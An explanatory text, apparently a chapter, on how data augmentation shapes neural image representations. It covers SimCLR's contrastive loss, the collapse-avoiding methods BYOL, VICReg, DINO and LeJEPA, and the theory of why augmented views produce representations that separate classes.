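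Augmentation changes how a network represents ordinary pictures too. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (He, Williams and Harvey, 2026) compares how networks trained with different augmentations represent the same 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures. Two networks can store the same information along different axes, so the researchers first rotated and rescaled the representations to match as closely as possible. The remaining difference was in shape, meaning which pictures lie near which others.

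Strengthening an augmentation moved the network's shape steadily away from that of the unaugmented network. Different augmentations moved it in different directions, typically 60 to 81 degrees apart. Random directions in a space with about a million dimensions would be almost exactly 90 degrees apart, so the effects overlap a little but are mostly distinct. Mild augmentation had a modest effect by this measure. Adding noise to square patches of the pictures changed the shape about as much as restarting training with different random weights did, until the noise reached a strength of around 0.2.

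### Invariant predictions without an invariant representation

The augmented loss depends only on the network's predictions. Sevetlidis (2026) proves in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* that predictions alone do not determine whether a representation is invariant.

Two networks can make identical predictions even though only one of them has an invariant representation. For example, a cat detector might have a representation that stays the same however the photograph is turned. If we add a number that records the photograph's angle, and the final classifier multiplies that number by zero, every prediction stays the same, and so does the loss on any dataset. But the representation now changes whenever the photograph turns, so it is no longer invariant. Testing on labelled pictures therefore cannot show which of the two networks has the invariant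 representation.

The difference matters when somebody reuses the representation, because a linear probe could recover the angle from the second detector but not from the first. Anyone who claims that a representation is invariant therefore needs to measure the invariance directly, as Lin and colleagues did, or rely on a training method or network design that imposes it.

Trained networks show a gap of this kind. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, trained small networks on 10,000 handwritten digits in all four quarter-turns, leaving out the 9s to avoid confusion with the 6s. The network trained on rotated copies got 94.0% right, and one with the symmetry built into its first layer got 94.6%, so judged by accuracy the two had learned almost the same thing.

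The researchers then made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a decision, and rotated the maps for the four versions of each digit back to the same orientation. The maps matched perfectly for the network with built-in symmetry (similarity 1.00), but their similarity was only 0.17 for the augmented network. The augmented network had learned largely separate features for each orientation. Its representations of the four versions of a digit could be far apart, as long as they all fell within the region for the correct class.

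### Unfamiliar inputs

Separate features for each orientation are enough for digits like those in the training set, but there is no reason to expect them to give matching outputs on other images. Moskalev and colleagues tested this by gradually blending the digits with pictures of clothing and measuring how much the predictions changed when they rotated the blended images. The augmented network's invariance deteriorated rapidly even with a small proportion of clothing, while the network with built-in symmetry stayed invariant throughout.

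They also added a penalty to the loss for any change in the network's raw scores under rotation. This raised the similarity of the saliency maps to 0.95 and kept the predictions nearly invariant on the blended pictures, but accuracy on the digits fell from 94.0% to 87.9%. Their explanation is that the easiest way for the network to reduce the penalty is to become less sensitive to every change in the input, including those that distinguish one digit from another.

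These were small, fully connected networks with no built-in treatment of nearby pixels, and the pictures were simple, so the size of the effect may well differ in larger image networks. There is some evidence that the weakness is more general. Shen and colleagues cite a study of image networks trained with extensive shifting and rescaling, whose answers still changed when pictures far from the training data were shifted by a single pixel.

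### Ensembles that become equivariant

An ensemble is a group of networks that start from different random weights, train separately and then average their predictions. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that if the networks are extremely wide and train on every transformed copy, the average prediction is exactly equivariant, even though the individual networks are not. This holds at every stage of training and for any input, including inputs unlike the training data.

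Networks trained on transformed copies can give predictions that, averaged over random starting weights, stay the same when the input is transformed. For example, if the only transformation is a half-turn, one network might score a photograph 0.9 upright and 0.5 upside down. Moving each weight that belongs to a pixel to the diametrically opposite pixel gives a second network that scores the photograph 0.5 upright and 0.9 upside down. If the starting weights are random, with no preferred orientation, the two networks are equally likely. The augmented training set is unchanged by a half-turn, so both networks receive matching adjustments and keep this relationship throughout training. Their average score is 0.7 in either orientation. The same argument applies to photographs that don't resemble the training data.

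Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, showed that the networks in the ensemble don't have to be wide. Their proof also covers training with randomly drawn copies and infinite groups such as rotations by any angle. It requires the starting weights to have a symmetric distribution, which the usual random starts can provide, and a network design that does not favour one orientation. A network with lopsided filters fails the second condition, because turning such a filter gives one the network cannot represent.

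This does not contradict the findings of Moskalev and colleagues, who tested single networks. Each network in an ensemble still departs from invariance, and the departures cancel only when the outputs are averaged. The cancellation is exact for an average over all possible starting weights, but a real ensemble contains only a handful of networks. Gerken and Kessel found that small ensembles were still close to invariant in tests on a physics simulation, pictures of clothing and images of tissue samples.

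An equivariant answer can still be wrong. For example, an ensemble trained only on digits might classify a jacket as an 8 at every angle. For a small group, averaging one network's outputs over the orbit is also simpler than using an ensemble, though the compute it takes grows with the orbit, while an ensemble's compute depends on the number of networks.

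## How does SimCLR learn from images without labels?

Without labels, a program cannot measure how wrong a prediction is, so it cannot compute the augmented loss described in the previous section. But it can still record which altered copies came from which photograph, and SimCLR trains a network using only that information. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues developed the method at Google and described it in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). The first author, Ting Chen, is not the Chen of the group-theoretic framework. The researchers acknowledge that almost every component had appeared in earlier work and credit their results to the combination.

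SimCLR is a form of contrastive learning. It trains a network on augmented copies of pictures, called views. The network learns to give similar outputs to two views of the same picture (a positive pair) and dissimilar outputs to views of different pictures (negatives).

### The algorithm step by step

Each training step starts with a batch of N pictures (4,096 by default). The program makes two views of each picture, choosing new random settings for each view. It cuts out a rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the picture, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and mirrors it half of the time. It then usually distorts the colours, for example by multiplying the contrast by a factor between 0.2 and 1.8. It turns a fifth of the views grey and blurs half of all views. These changes are much stronger than those in the leaf project, where the crops kept at least 70% of the original scale.

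An encoder, usually a ResNet-50, turns each view into a representation h of 2,048 numbers. The projection head, a small network with one hidden layer, then turns h into a list z of 128 numbers. Its formula is z = W₂ σ(W₁ h), where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights and σ replaces negative numbers with zero.

The loss compares the z's of all 2N views in the batch. For any one view, the other view of the same picture is the positive, and the remaining 2(N − 1) views are the negatives. A batch of 4,096 pictures therefore provides 8,190 negatives for each view. Some negatives show the same kind of object as the view they are compared with, and the loss pushes those away too. With 1,000 classes of similar size, this applies to about four of the other 4,095 pictures.

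Training adjusts the encoder and the head together. SimCLR then discards the head, and a linear probe or later task uses the encoder's output, h. After SimCLR trained a ResNet-50 for 1,000 passes through ImageNet, a linear probe on the network classified 69.3% of test pictures correctly, compared with 76.5% for the same architecture trained with labels. A linear probe on a SimCLR network four times as wide also reached 76.5%. Fine-tuning the standard-width network on 1% of the labels gave 48.3% accuracy, nearly twice that of training on those labels without SimCLR.

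### The loss and its temperature

SimCLR measures how alike two z's are by their cosine similarity. This is the dot product after scaling each list to length 1, and it ranges from −1 to 1. For view i and its positive j, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over every view except i itself, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Chen's group named this loss NT-Xent, for "normalized temperature-scaled cross entropy". The fraction in the brackets works like the probability of picking the right partner from all the other views. The loss is zero if that probability is 1, and the program averages it over all 2N views.

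Two photographs, one of a cat and one of a car, give four views. Suppose the first cat view has a similarity of 0.9 to the other cat view, and of 0.5 and 0.1 to the two car views. Dividing each similarity by a temperature of 0.5 and taking exponentials gives e^1.8 = 6.05, e^1.0 = 2.72 and e^0.2 = 1.22. The matching view's fraction of the total is 6.05/9.99 = 0.606, and the loss, the negative logarithm of that fraction, is about 0.50. At a temperature of 0.1, the exponentials are 8,103, 148 and 2.7, so the fraction is 0.98 and the loss is about 0.02.

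Lowering the temperature exaggerates the differences between similarities. The loss pushes a view away from each negative with a force proportional to that negative's exponential. At a temperature of 0.5, the more similar car view receives 69% of the total push, and at 0.1 it receives 98%. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives that are hardest to tell from the positive.

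Too much concentration makes the representation worse. After 100 passes through ImageNet, linear probes reached 59.7% at a temperature of 0.05, 64.4% at 0.1, 60.7% at 0.5 and 58.0% at 1. The researchers also tried plain dot products, without scaling the lists to length 1. This network did better at the matching task, picking the right partner 92% of the time against 88% for the best scaled version, but its representation was worse, and the probe reached only 57%.

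A larger batch contains more negatives, which helped most when training was short. After 100 passes through the data, accuracy was 57.5% with 256 images per batch and 64.6% with 4,096. After 800 passes, it was 66.6% and 68.9%. Part of the gap at 100 passes came from tuning. When the researchers changed the rule that sets the size of the weight adjustments, accuracy after 100 passes rose to 62.8% for the small batches and hardly changed for the large ones.

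### Which transformations matter

To find out which augmentations SimCLR needs, Chen's group tested them singly and in pairs. The candidates included cropping, rotation, blanking out a patch, colour distortion, blur and a filter that highlights edges. ImageNet photographs come in different sizes, so the group first randomly cropped every picture, then applied the transformations under test to only one of its two views. This asymmetry lowered accuracy overall but let the group compare the transformations.

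No single transformation was enough to produce a good representation, even though the network learned to match the views almost perfectly. Combining two transformations made the matching harder but the representation much better. The pair that worked best was random cropping with colour distortion.

Cropping creates a useful task because the two views often show different parts of a scene. If one crop contains a whole dog and the other only its head, the network has to give both crops similar outputs. But a network can also match crops more easily by comparing their colours, without learning anything about dogs. Most crops of a beach photograph are largely blue and sand-coloured, while crops of a forest are largely green. Chen's group plotted colour histograms, which count how many pixels have each intensity, for several crops of two pictures. The histograms alone were enough to tell which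 picture a crop came from.

Colour distortion makes this shortcut unreliable, since two crops of the same beach may now have different colours. Shen and colleagues described the same effect in training with labels, where augmentation makes an easy but unhelpful clue harder to learn. The shortcut was a conjecture by Chen's group, but a later experiment supports it. In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (2020), Grill, Strub and colleagues removed colour distortion from their own copy of SimCLR, and accuracy fell by 22.2 percentage points. With crops as the only augmentation, it fell from 67.9% to 40.3%.

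The same distortion affects training with labels differently. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, measured with a linear probe, and for one trained with labels.

| Augmentation | SimCLR | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion at 1/8 strength | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| 1/4 strength | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| 1/2 strength | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| Full strength | 63.2% | 75.7% |
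| Full strength, plus blur | 64.5% | 75.4% |
| AutoAugment | 61.1% | 77.1% |

AutoAugment is a set of image transformations found by an automated search for the highest accuracy in training with labels. It worked best for training with labels, but SimCLR did better with simple cropping and strong colour distortion. A network trained with labels learns to use whatever separates the classes, which often includes colour. In SimCLR, only the augmentations determine which differences between images the network learns to ignore.

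Strong distortion seems to slow labelled training more than it limits the final result. The labelled networks in the table made 90 passes through the data. In a separate test with 500 passes, a network trained with colour distortion and blur reached 76.7%, slightly ahead of 76.2% with crops alone.

SimCLR also had to stop the network from matching views without using the content of the pictures. Standard ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each layer using averages over the batch. Large batches are spread over many chips, and each chip normally computes its own averages. Both views of a picture were on the same chip, so these averages leaked information about which views belonged together. SimCLR prevents this by computing the averages across all chips.

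### What the projection head removes

SimCLR discards its projection head after training because a linear probe on h, the head's input, scored over 10 points higher than a probe on z, its output. Training with a head also improved h. A probe on h scored about 3 points higher when the head had a hidden layer than when it was linear, and over 10 points higher than when there was no head. The length of z made little difference.

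Chen and colleagues suspected that the loss causes z to lose information. The loss trains z to be the same for both views, so the head can remove anything that the augmentations change, such as colour or orientation, even if a later task needs it. To test this, they added extra transformations to the training, such as rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and then trained small classifiers to predict from h or z which transformation a picture had undergone.

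| What the classifier had to identify | Chance | From h | From z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The classifier predicted the rotation correctly from h about two times in three, but from z it did hardly better than guessing. Both h and z had 2,048 numbers in this test, so a difference in length does not explain the result. Much of the invariance that the loss rewards arises in the head, so h, the layer that people reuse, is less invariant than the training objective suggests. Similarly, the representation in Sevetlidis's cat detector recorded the photograph's angle, while its final classifier ignored it.

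The separation isn't complete, though. The classifier could still tell grey views from coloured ones using z, even though training had included random greyscale. It also predicted rotation from h with only 67.6% accuracy, so some information about rotation was missing from h or hard to extract.

### Collapse

Joint-embedding methods train the representations of two views to agree, with or without negatives. A network trained only for agreement can succeed by outputting the same numbers for every picture, a failure called collapse. Such a network is perfectly invariant but useless, because it lacks the selectivity that Anselmi and colleagues required.

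With negatives, collapse gives a high loss. If every z is identical, every similarity is 1, and the probability of picking the right partner is one in 2N − 1. In the example with the cat and the car, the loss would then be log 3, or 1.10, instead of 0.50. With 4,096 pictures it would be about 9.

A milder form of collapse, called dimensional collapse, can still occur. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) shows that contrastive training can leave the z's in a small part of the available space, as if many of the 128 numbers repeated information in the others. It attributes this to augmentation that varies some features too strongly and to the training process's own tendency towards solutions with few independent directions. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), dimensional collapse affects the output of the projection head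 but not the representation before it, which is another reason to discard the head.

Using negatives takes a lot of computation because the network has to compare each view with thousands of others. Several groups therefore looked for ways to prevent collapse without negatives.

### BYOL: predicting a slower copy

Grill and his colleagues at DeepMind found that a linear probe on a network with random weights scored 1.4% on ImageNet. When they trained a second network to predict the random network's outputs for other views of the same pictures, a linear probe on the second network scored 18.8%. Because the second network had learned more useful features than the one it was predicting, they reasoned that a network might keep improving by predicting successively better versions of itself.

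BYOL uses two networks. The "online" network has an encoder, a projection head and a small predictor network, while the "target" network has only an encoder and a projection head. Each receives a different view of the same picture, and the online network learns to predict the target's output. The loss is 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine similarity between the prediction and the target's output. Training adjusts only the online network's weights to reduce this loss. The target's weights move slowly towards the online network's, for example by 1% of the difference at each step.

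BYOL could bring its loss to zero by giving every image the same output, but it didn't collapse in this way. After 300 passes through the data, it reached 72.5% accuracy. Accuracy was only 0.2% without the predictor and 0.3% without the slowly updated target network, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

Grill and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Training never adjusts the target's weights to reduce the loss, so it does not push the target directly towards a constant output. With the best possible predictor, the error depends on how uncertain the target's output remains once the online output is known, and discarding information from the online output can never reduce that uncertainty. A constant output is therefore possible but, they argue, unstable. In support, they found that they could remove the slow target without collapse if the predictor learned faster than the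 rest of the network and so stayed close to optimal. That version reached 66.5% accuracy.

BYOL also depended less on colour distortion. Removing it lowered BYOL's accuracy by 9.1 points and SimCLR's by 22.2, and with crops alone BYOL still reached 59.4%. This is probably because BYOL's online network has to predict everything in the target's output, whereas a contrastive network only has to learn enough to tell the pictures apart.

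### VICReg: penalising collapse directly

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021) pointed out in *VICReg* that nobody fully understood why methods like BYOL avoid collapse. They designed a loss to prevent it explicitly. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms. The invariance term is the squared distance between the outputs for two views of an image. The variance term penalizes each output number whose standard deviation across the batch falls below 1. The covariance term penalizes pairs of output numbers that vary together.

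The variance and covariance terms penalize different failures. Suppose the network outputs two numbers per picture. If a batch of four pictures all give (0.3, 0.3), the standard deviations are zero and the variance penalty is at its maximum. If the outputs are (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, −1), each number varies enough but the second repeats the first, so the variance penalty is zero and the covariance penalty is 1.78. If the outputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), both penalties are zero.

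The variance term has to use the standard deviation, because a penalty on the variance itself would have almost no gradient when the outputs were already close together, which is when the penalty matters most.

With neither penalty, the network collapsed. After 100 passes through the data, accuracy was 57.5% with the variance penalty alone and 68.6% with both penalties. Adding the variance penalty to BYOL raised its accuracy from 69.3% to 70.2%. Bardes and colleagues suggest that BYOL may suffer from a very slow collapse that the added penalty prevents.

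### DINO: centring and sharpening

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron et al., 2021) introduced DINO. Like BYOL, it trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network, which is a slowly updated copy of the student. The student receives both small and large crops of an image while the teacher receives only large ones, so the student learns to infer the whole scene from a small part of it.

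The student and teacher networks each give a picture a score in many categories that have no predefined meaning, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Training could collapse if the networks put every picture in the same category, or if they gave every category the same probability for every picture.

DINO applies two operations to the teacher's scores. Centring subtracts each category's running average, which prevents one category from winning every time but pushes the probabilities towards being equal. Sharpening counteracts this by using a low temperature to exaggerate the remaining differences. Suppose there are three categories with average scores of 5, 1 and 0, and the teacher gives one picture 5.2, 1.0 and 0.1. Without centring, the first category would win for nearly every picture. Centring leaves 0.2, 0 and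 0.1, which at a temperature of 1 give probabilities of 37%, 30% and 33%. At DINO's starting temperature of 0.04, they become 92%, 1% and 8%. The picture is now assigned mostly to the first category because its score there is the furthest above average.

DINO worked particularly well with vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and process them as a sequence. One such network reached 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe. Its internal activity also traced the outlines of objects, though it had no outlines to learn from in training.

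The next table compares the four methods on the same network, a ResNet-50, using linear probes on ImageNet.

| Method | What prevents collapse | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Views of other pictures as negatives | 69.3% |
| BYOL | A predictor and a slowly updated target | 74.3% |
| VICReg | Penalties on low variance and on redundancy | 73.2% |
| DINO | Centring and sharpening of a slowly updated teacher | 75.3% |

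How the methods prevent collapse explains only part of the differences. SwAV, which sorts pictures into clusters, improved from 71.8% to 75.3% when trained with extra small crops like those in DINO. The newer methods also still depend on other pictures in the batch, VICReg through its penalties and DINO through its averages, though neither compares pictures one by one.

### What has succeeded SimCLR

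As of late 2026, SimCLR matters mainly as the origin of later methods. BYOL adopted its augmentations, and DINO used BYOL's colour distortion and blur. According to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*, the original DINO models had up to 80 million weights and learned from a million pictures, while DINOv2 had a billion weights and learned from 142 million. DINOv3, from August 2025, has 7 billion weights. *UltraBench 2* (2026), which tests image networks on ultrasound scans, reports that DINOv3 learned from 1.689 billion pictures from public Instagram posts and uses it as a strong general-purpose baseline.

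Agreement between views is no longer the only training signal. *Pretext Matters* (2026) explains that DINOv2 added masked image modelling, in which the student learns to predict the teacher's output for image patches hidden from the student. This helps the student represent fine local detail. Other methods have used masking instead of hand-made augmentations, as a later section describes.

Scaling up also made the representations of individual patches gradually worse, which Siméoni and colleagues observed in long training runs of models with more than about 300 million weights. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, keeps the similarities between a picture's patches close to those a teacher network computes. Gram anchoring contributed to DINOv3's large lead over DINOv2 in labelling every pixel of a scene.

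Researchers are still improving on this method. *CODI* (2026) reports an alternative to Gram anchoring that scored 2.9 points higher at labelling pixels when the two were compared on small networks. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes LingBot-Vision, which has 1.1 billion weights and learned from 161 million pictures, about a tenth as many as DINOv3 used. Its training hides patches around object boundaries.

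In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare the existing tricks against collapse to "a game of Whac-A-Mole" and try to replace them with a single principle. They argue that the representations of all pictures together should form an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction.

When the later task is unknown and labelled examples are few, it is best to spread a given total variance evenly across a representation's features. Suppose a representation has two independent features, and a linear probe has to estimate a weight for each from a small labelled set. The uncertainty in each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its feature. If both variances are 1, the total uncertainty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. If they are 1.9 and 0.1, the total variance is the same, but the total uncertainty is proportional to 0.53 + 10, or about five times as much.

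LeJEPA projects a batch of representations onto many random directions and penalises any direction in which the values do not follow a specified bell curve. A collapsed batch fails this test because all its values are equal. The method needs no negatives, slow teacher or predictor. It reached 79% on ImageNet, slightly less than DINO had reached in 2021 with a smaller network, so its main advantage is simplicity.

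Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute the principle that representations should form a round Gaussian cloud. They found that LeJEPA's representations do not form one. They argue that the two parts of its loss conflict, because a representation's length is independent of its direction in a round Gaussian cloud, but training two views to agree ties length and direction together. Their alternative, PolarReg, controls the distributions of length and direction separately. It matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

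## Why do augmented views lead to representations that separate classes?

SimCLR trains without class labels, and its loss pushes apart images of two different cats just as it does images of a cat and a car. Yet a linear probe on the trained network can distinguish cats from cars.

A small example shows why this separation is puzzling. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, scaled to unit length, so that each photograph is a point on a circle. The dataset contains two cats and two cars, the views of each photograph share one point, and the four points form a square. A straight line can separate the cats from the cars if the cats are at neighbouring corners, but not if they are at opposite corners. The NT-Xent loss is the same in both arrangements, about 0.46 at a temperature of 0.5, because each photograph still has two neighbours and one opposite.

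Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) prove a general version of this in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*. A network that scatters photographs at random over a sphere, but gives all views of one photograph the same output, minimizes the contrastive loss. With many photographs, though, a classifier on that representation does hardly better than guessing.

### Alignment and uniformity

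In *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, Wang and Isola (2020) showed that the contrastive loss rewards alignment and uniformity. Scaling every output to length 1 places it on the surface of a sphere, or a hypersphere if it has more than three numbers. Alignment means that two views of the same picture land close together. Uniformity means that the outputs for all pictures spread evenly over the sphere, which preserves as much information about the pictures as possible.

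They measure alignment by the average squared distance between the two views in a positive pair. For uniformity they use

log E[ exp(−2 ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) ],

where f is the network and x and y are views drawn independently of each other. Lower values are better for both. If the network has collapsed, every distance is zero and the uniformity measure is 0. For the four photographs at the corners of a square it is −1.35, whichever corners the cats occupy.

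Wang and Isola prove that as the number of negatives grows, the contrastive loss approaches the sum of two terms and a constant. Perfect alignment minimises the first term, and perfect uniformity minimises the second. No encoder can achieve both on a finite dataset, because perfect alignment maps all views of a photograph to one point, and a finite number of points cannot be perfectly uniform.

To test whether these properties matter in practice, they trained 306 networks on STL-10, a set of small photographs, with different mixtures of the losses. The most accurate networks scored well on both measures. When they continued training a network that had been trained at a poor temperature, optimizing only one property lowered its accuracy, while optimizing both raised it. Replacing the contrastive loss with the two measures increased accuracy from 80.5% to 81.2%. On text, where the task was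 to judge whether film reviews were positive, the same replacement reduced accuracy from 77.5% to 73.8%.

Good representations have alignment and uniformity, but these properties cannot fully explain why classes separate, because the bad arrangement of cats and cars scores just as well on both. Something else must determine which photographs become neighbours.

### How overlapping views link pictures

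One candidate is that strong augmentation can make views of different pictures look alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two cars whose crops both show a tyre. A crop of a car and a crop of a pen are much less likely to match. The same could happen with three cats:

```
Photo A             Photo B             Photo C
cat's face          whole cat           cat from behind
      \             /       \             /
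       crop of an ear        crop of a tail
```

Training makes the network give similar outputs to all views of photo A, including the crop of the ear. It does the same for photo B, which can produce the same ear crop as well as a crop of the tail. Photo C can produce that tail crop too. Because the network always gives the same output for the same input, A and C end up close together although they share no view. Moving C to the far side of the sphere would break alignment somewhere along this chain. If no such chain connects a cat to a car, uniformity can push the two groups apart without worsening alignment.

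*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem about why augmented views lead to representations that separate classes. It defines an augmentation graph, in which each point is a possible view and the strength of the link between two views is the probability of drawing both from the same picture. Pictures of two very different French bulldogs may share no views, but a long sequence of pictures of intermediate bulldogs can connect them.

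They also replace SimCLR's loss with a similar one,

−2 E[ f(x)·f(x⁺) ] + E[ (f(x)·f(x⁻))² ],

where x and x⁺ are views of the same picture and x⁻ is an independently drawn view. Minimising this loss is equivalent to spectral clustering, an older method that finds groups in a graph from the main eigenvectors of its table of links. If the graph consists of separate groups, those eigenvectors show which group each view belongs to.

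Their bound says that the error of a linear probe is at most about

α / ρ²,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here α is the error rate of the best possible classifier that has to guess a picture's class from a single view, so it is small when augmentation rarely blurs the line between classes. The number ρ measures how tightly each cluster holds together. However one cuts a cluster in two, at least one piece loses a share ρ of its links. If α is 1 in 100,000 and ρ is 0.05, the bound is about 0.4%. If the clusters are looser and ρ is 0.01, it rises to 10%.

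The theorem assumes that the representation has more than twice as many dimensions as the graph has clusters, and that the network is flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss. A class may consist of several clusters, such as breeds of dog, because the probe can combine them. The number of labelled examples the probe needs grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, so learning the representation from unlabelled pictures can reduce the need for labels.

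Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for the loss that SimCLR-like methods use. They assume that a view almost always keeps its picture's class (with an exception rate α), that chains of shared views connect all the pictures in each class, and that the trained network places two views of one picture within a distance ε of each other. Then the loss of a simple classifier, which compares a picture with the average representation of each class, exceeds the suitably rescaled contrastive loss by at most

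2Dε + 4√α + e/√M,

where D measures the length of the chains and M is the number of negatives. Suppose D is 4, ε is 0.05, α is 1 in 10,000 and M is 8,190. The three terms are 0.40, 0.04 and 0.03, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from small misalignments adding up along the chain. The total, 0.47, is large. In this setting, with ten classes, guessing gives a classification loss of 2.30 and perfect separation gives about 1.38. The bound is therefore informative only if chains are short or alignment is very tight.

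### Separating content from style

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) offer a different explanation in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They assume that a few hidden variables, such as an object's shape, position and colour, determine each picture. They call the variables that augmentation never changes "content" and those it may change "style". Under their assumptions, a network that aligns the views while spreading its outputs as widely as possible recovers all of the content and none of the style.

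The proof first shows that no output number can depend on style, because a number that did would differ between some pairs of views and alignment would fail. It then shows that the network must keep all of the content, because discarding any of it would leave the outputs less spread out than they could be. The network may scramble the content, but the scrambling is reversible.

The theorem allows style to depend on content, as when hares have fur that matches their surroundings. Its other assumptions are strong:

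- The process that turns hidden variables into a picture is smooth and reversible, so a picture always reveals its variables. A cat hidden behind a sofa would violate this.
- Every combination of content and style can occur. A world in which cows stand only on grass would violate this.
- Augmentation never alters content, and each style variable has some chance of changing.
- The representation has as many numbers as there are content variables, and the supply of pictures is unlimited.

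The variables are also continuous, whereas an object's class is discrete, but von Kügelgen and colleagues expect the result to hold more broadly. *Position* (2025) describes another result of this kind, that SimCLR recovers all the hidden variables, including style. This result assumes that the variables are spread evenly over a sphere, that augmentation moves them by bell-shaped noise, and that the network is reversible.

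To test practical augmentations, von Kügelgen's group rendered pictures of seven kinds of 3D object, so they knew every hidden variable. They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR's loss and tried to predict the variables from its representation. In some runs, they made the second view by changing the hidden variables and rendering the scene again. The table gives the share of objects identified correctly and how much of the variation in background colour could be predicted from the representation (1 is all of it).

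| How the views differ | Object class | Background colour |
|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 14% | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 42% | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% | 0.02 |
| Re-rendered with new positions | 100% | 0.97 |

With small crops alone, the network recorded the background colour but nothing useful about the object, since its 14% accuracy is what guessing among seven classes would give. This is the colour shortcut from the previous section. Re-rendering with new positions changes only position, as the theorem requires, and the network then kept both the class and the colour. A crop can also cut out the object itself, which removes content. The theorem therefore describes an ideal augmentation better than it describes any particular crop. "Content" here means whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged, whether or not a later task needs it.

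### What a representation needs to serve every invariant task

Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, work backwards from the use of the representation. They put pictures that augmentation treats as equivalent into groups and consider every task whose answer is the same throughout each group. They prove that a representation is ideal for linear probes on all of these tasks exactly when it meets three conditions:

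- A linear classifier can tell from the representation which group a picture belongs to.
- Equivalent pictures have identical representations.
- The representations span at least as many dimensions as the number of groups minus one.

The square shows why the last condition matters. If cats, dogs, oranges and lemons sit at its four corners, in that order, a line can separate the animals from the fruit, but not the cats and oranges from the dogs and lemons. In three dimensions, the groups can sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, and a plane can then separate any selection of them from the rest.

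Dubois and colleagues also calculate how many labels an ideal representation needs. Because equivalent pictures coincide, one labelled picture settles the answer for its whole group, and errors come only from groups without a label. With C groups and n labelled pictures, the expected error on the hardest task is

(1 − 1/C)ⁿ.

If 20 labeled examples are drawn at random from 10 equally sized groups, on average 12% of the groups get no label. With 1,000 groups the share is 98%, and getting it down to 12% takes about 2,100 labels. Stronger augmentation merges groups, so the researchers recommend augmenting as strongly as possible without changing labels. In their tests on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, networks trained with stronger augmentation reached a given accuracy with fewer labels.

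Their theory also implies that SimCLR's representation should have more dimensions. They increased a ResNet-50's representation from 2,048 to 8,192 dimensions and used a projection head on only one of the two views. ImageNet accuracy after 100 passes through the data rose from 65.1% to 67.7%, mostly because of the added dimensions. Still, real photographs probably fall into far more groups than any practical representation has dimensions. The theory also asks too much by requiring the representation to work for every invariant task, since most ways of sorting pictures into two classes are of no interest.

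### The role of the network itself

All of these accounts depend on the augmentations and the loss, and include little about the network. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* that an explanation must also include inductive bias, the tendency of a network or training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well.

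They first checked whether views of different pictures overlap. For each class of CIFAR-10, they trained a classifier to identify which of the 5,000 pictures a view came from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time on new views, so views of different pictures hardly ever overlapped. They also proved that if views never overlap, some representation has the lowest possible contrastive loss but classifies almost at chance. Without overlap, no guarantee based only on the loss and the augmentations can be useful.

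HaoChen and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They point out that two pictures in a training set almost never share a view, so they define their graph over all possible pictures. The bulldogs that complete a chain therefore need not be in the dataset. But a network trains only on the pictures it has, so it must treat similar crops of two cats' ears alike. Whether it does depends on the network, so their result for finite datasets includes a measure of how complex the network's functions can be.

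Saunshi and colleagues use an artificial task to show how much the network can matter. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the label depends only on the first few entries. Augmentation multiplies the rest by a random factor between 0 and 1, which changes their size but not their sign.

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand to be good | 4.939 | 100% |
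| Constructed by hand to be bad | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear representation had the worst loss but the best accuracy of the three trained representations. A linear function cannot separate a number's sign from its size, so it matches the views best by ignoring the numbers that augmentation changes. A more flexible network can use the signs to identify each input, which lowers the loss without helping to predict the label.

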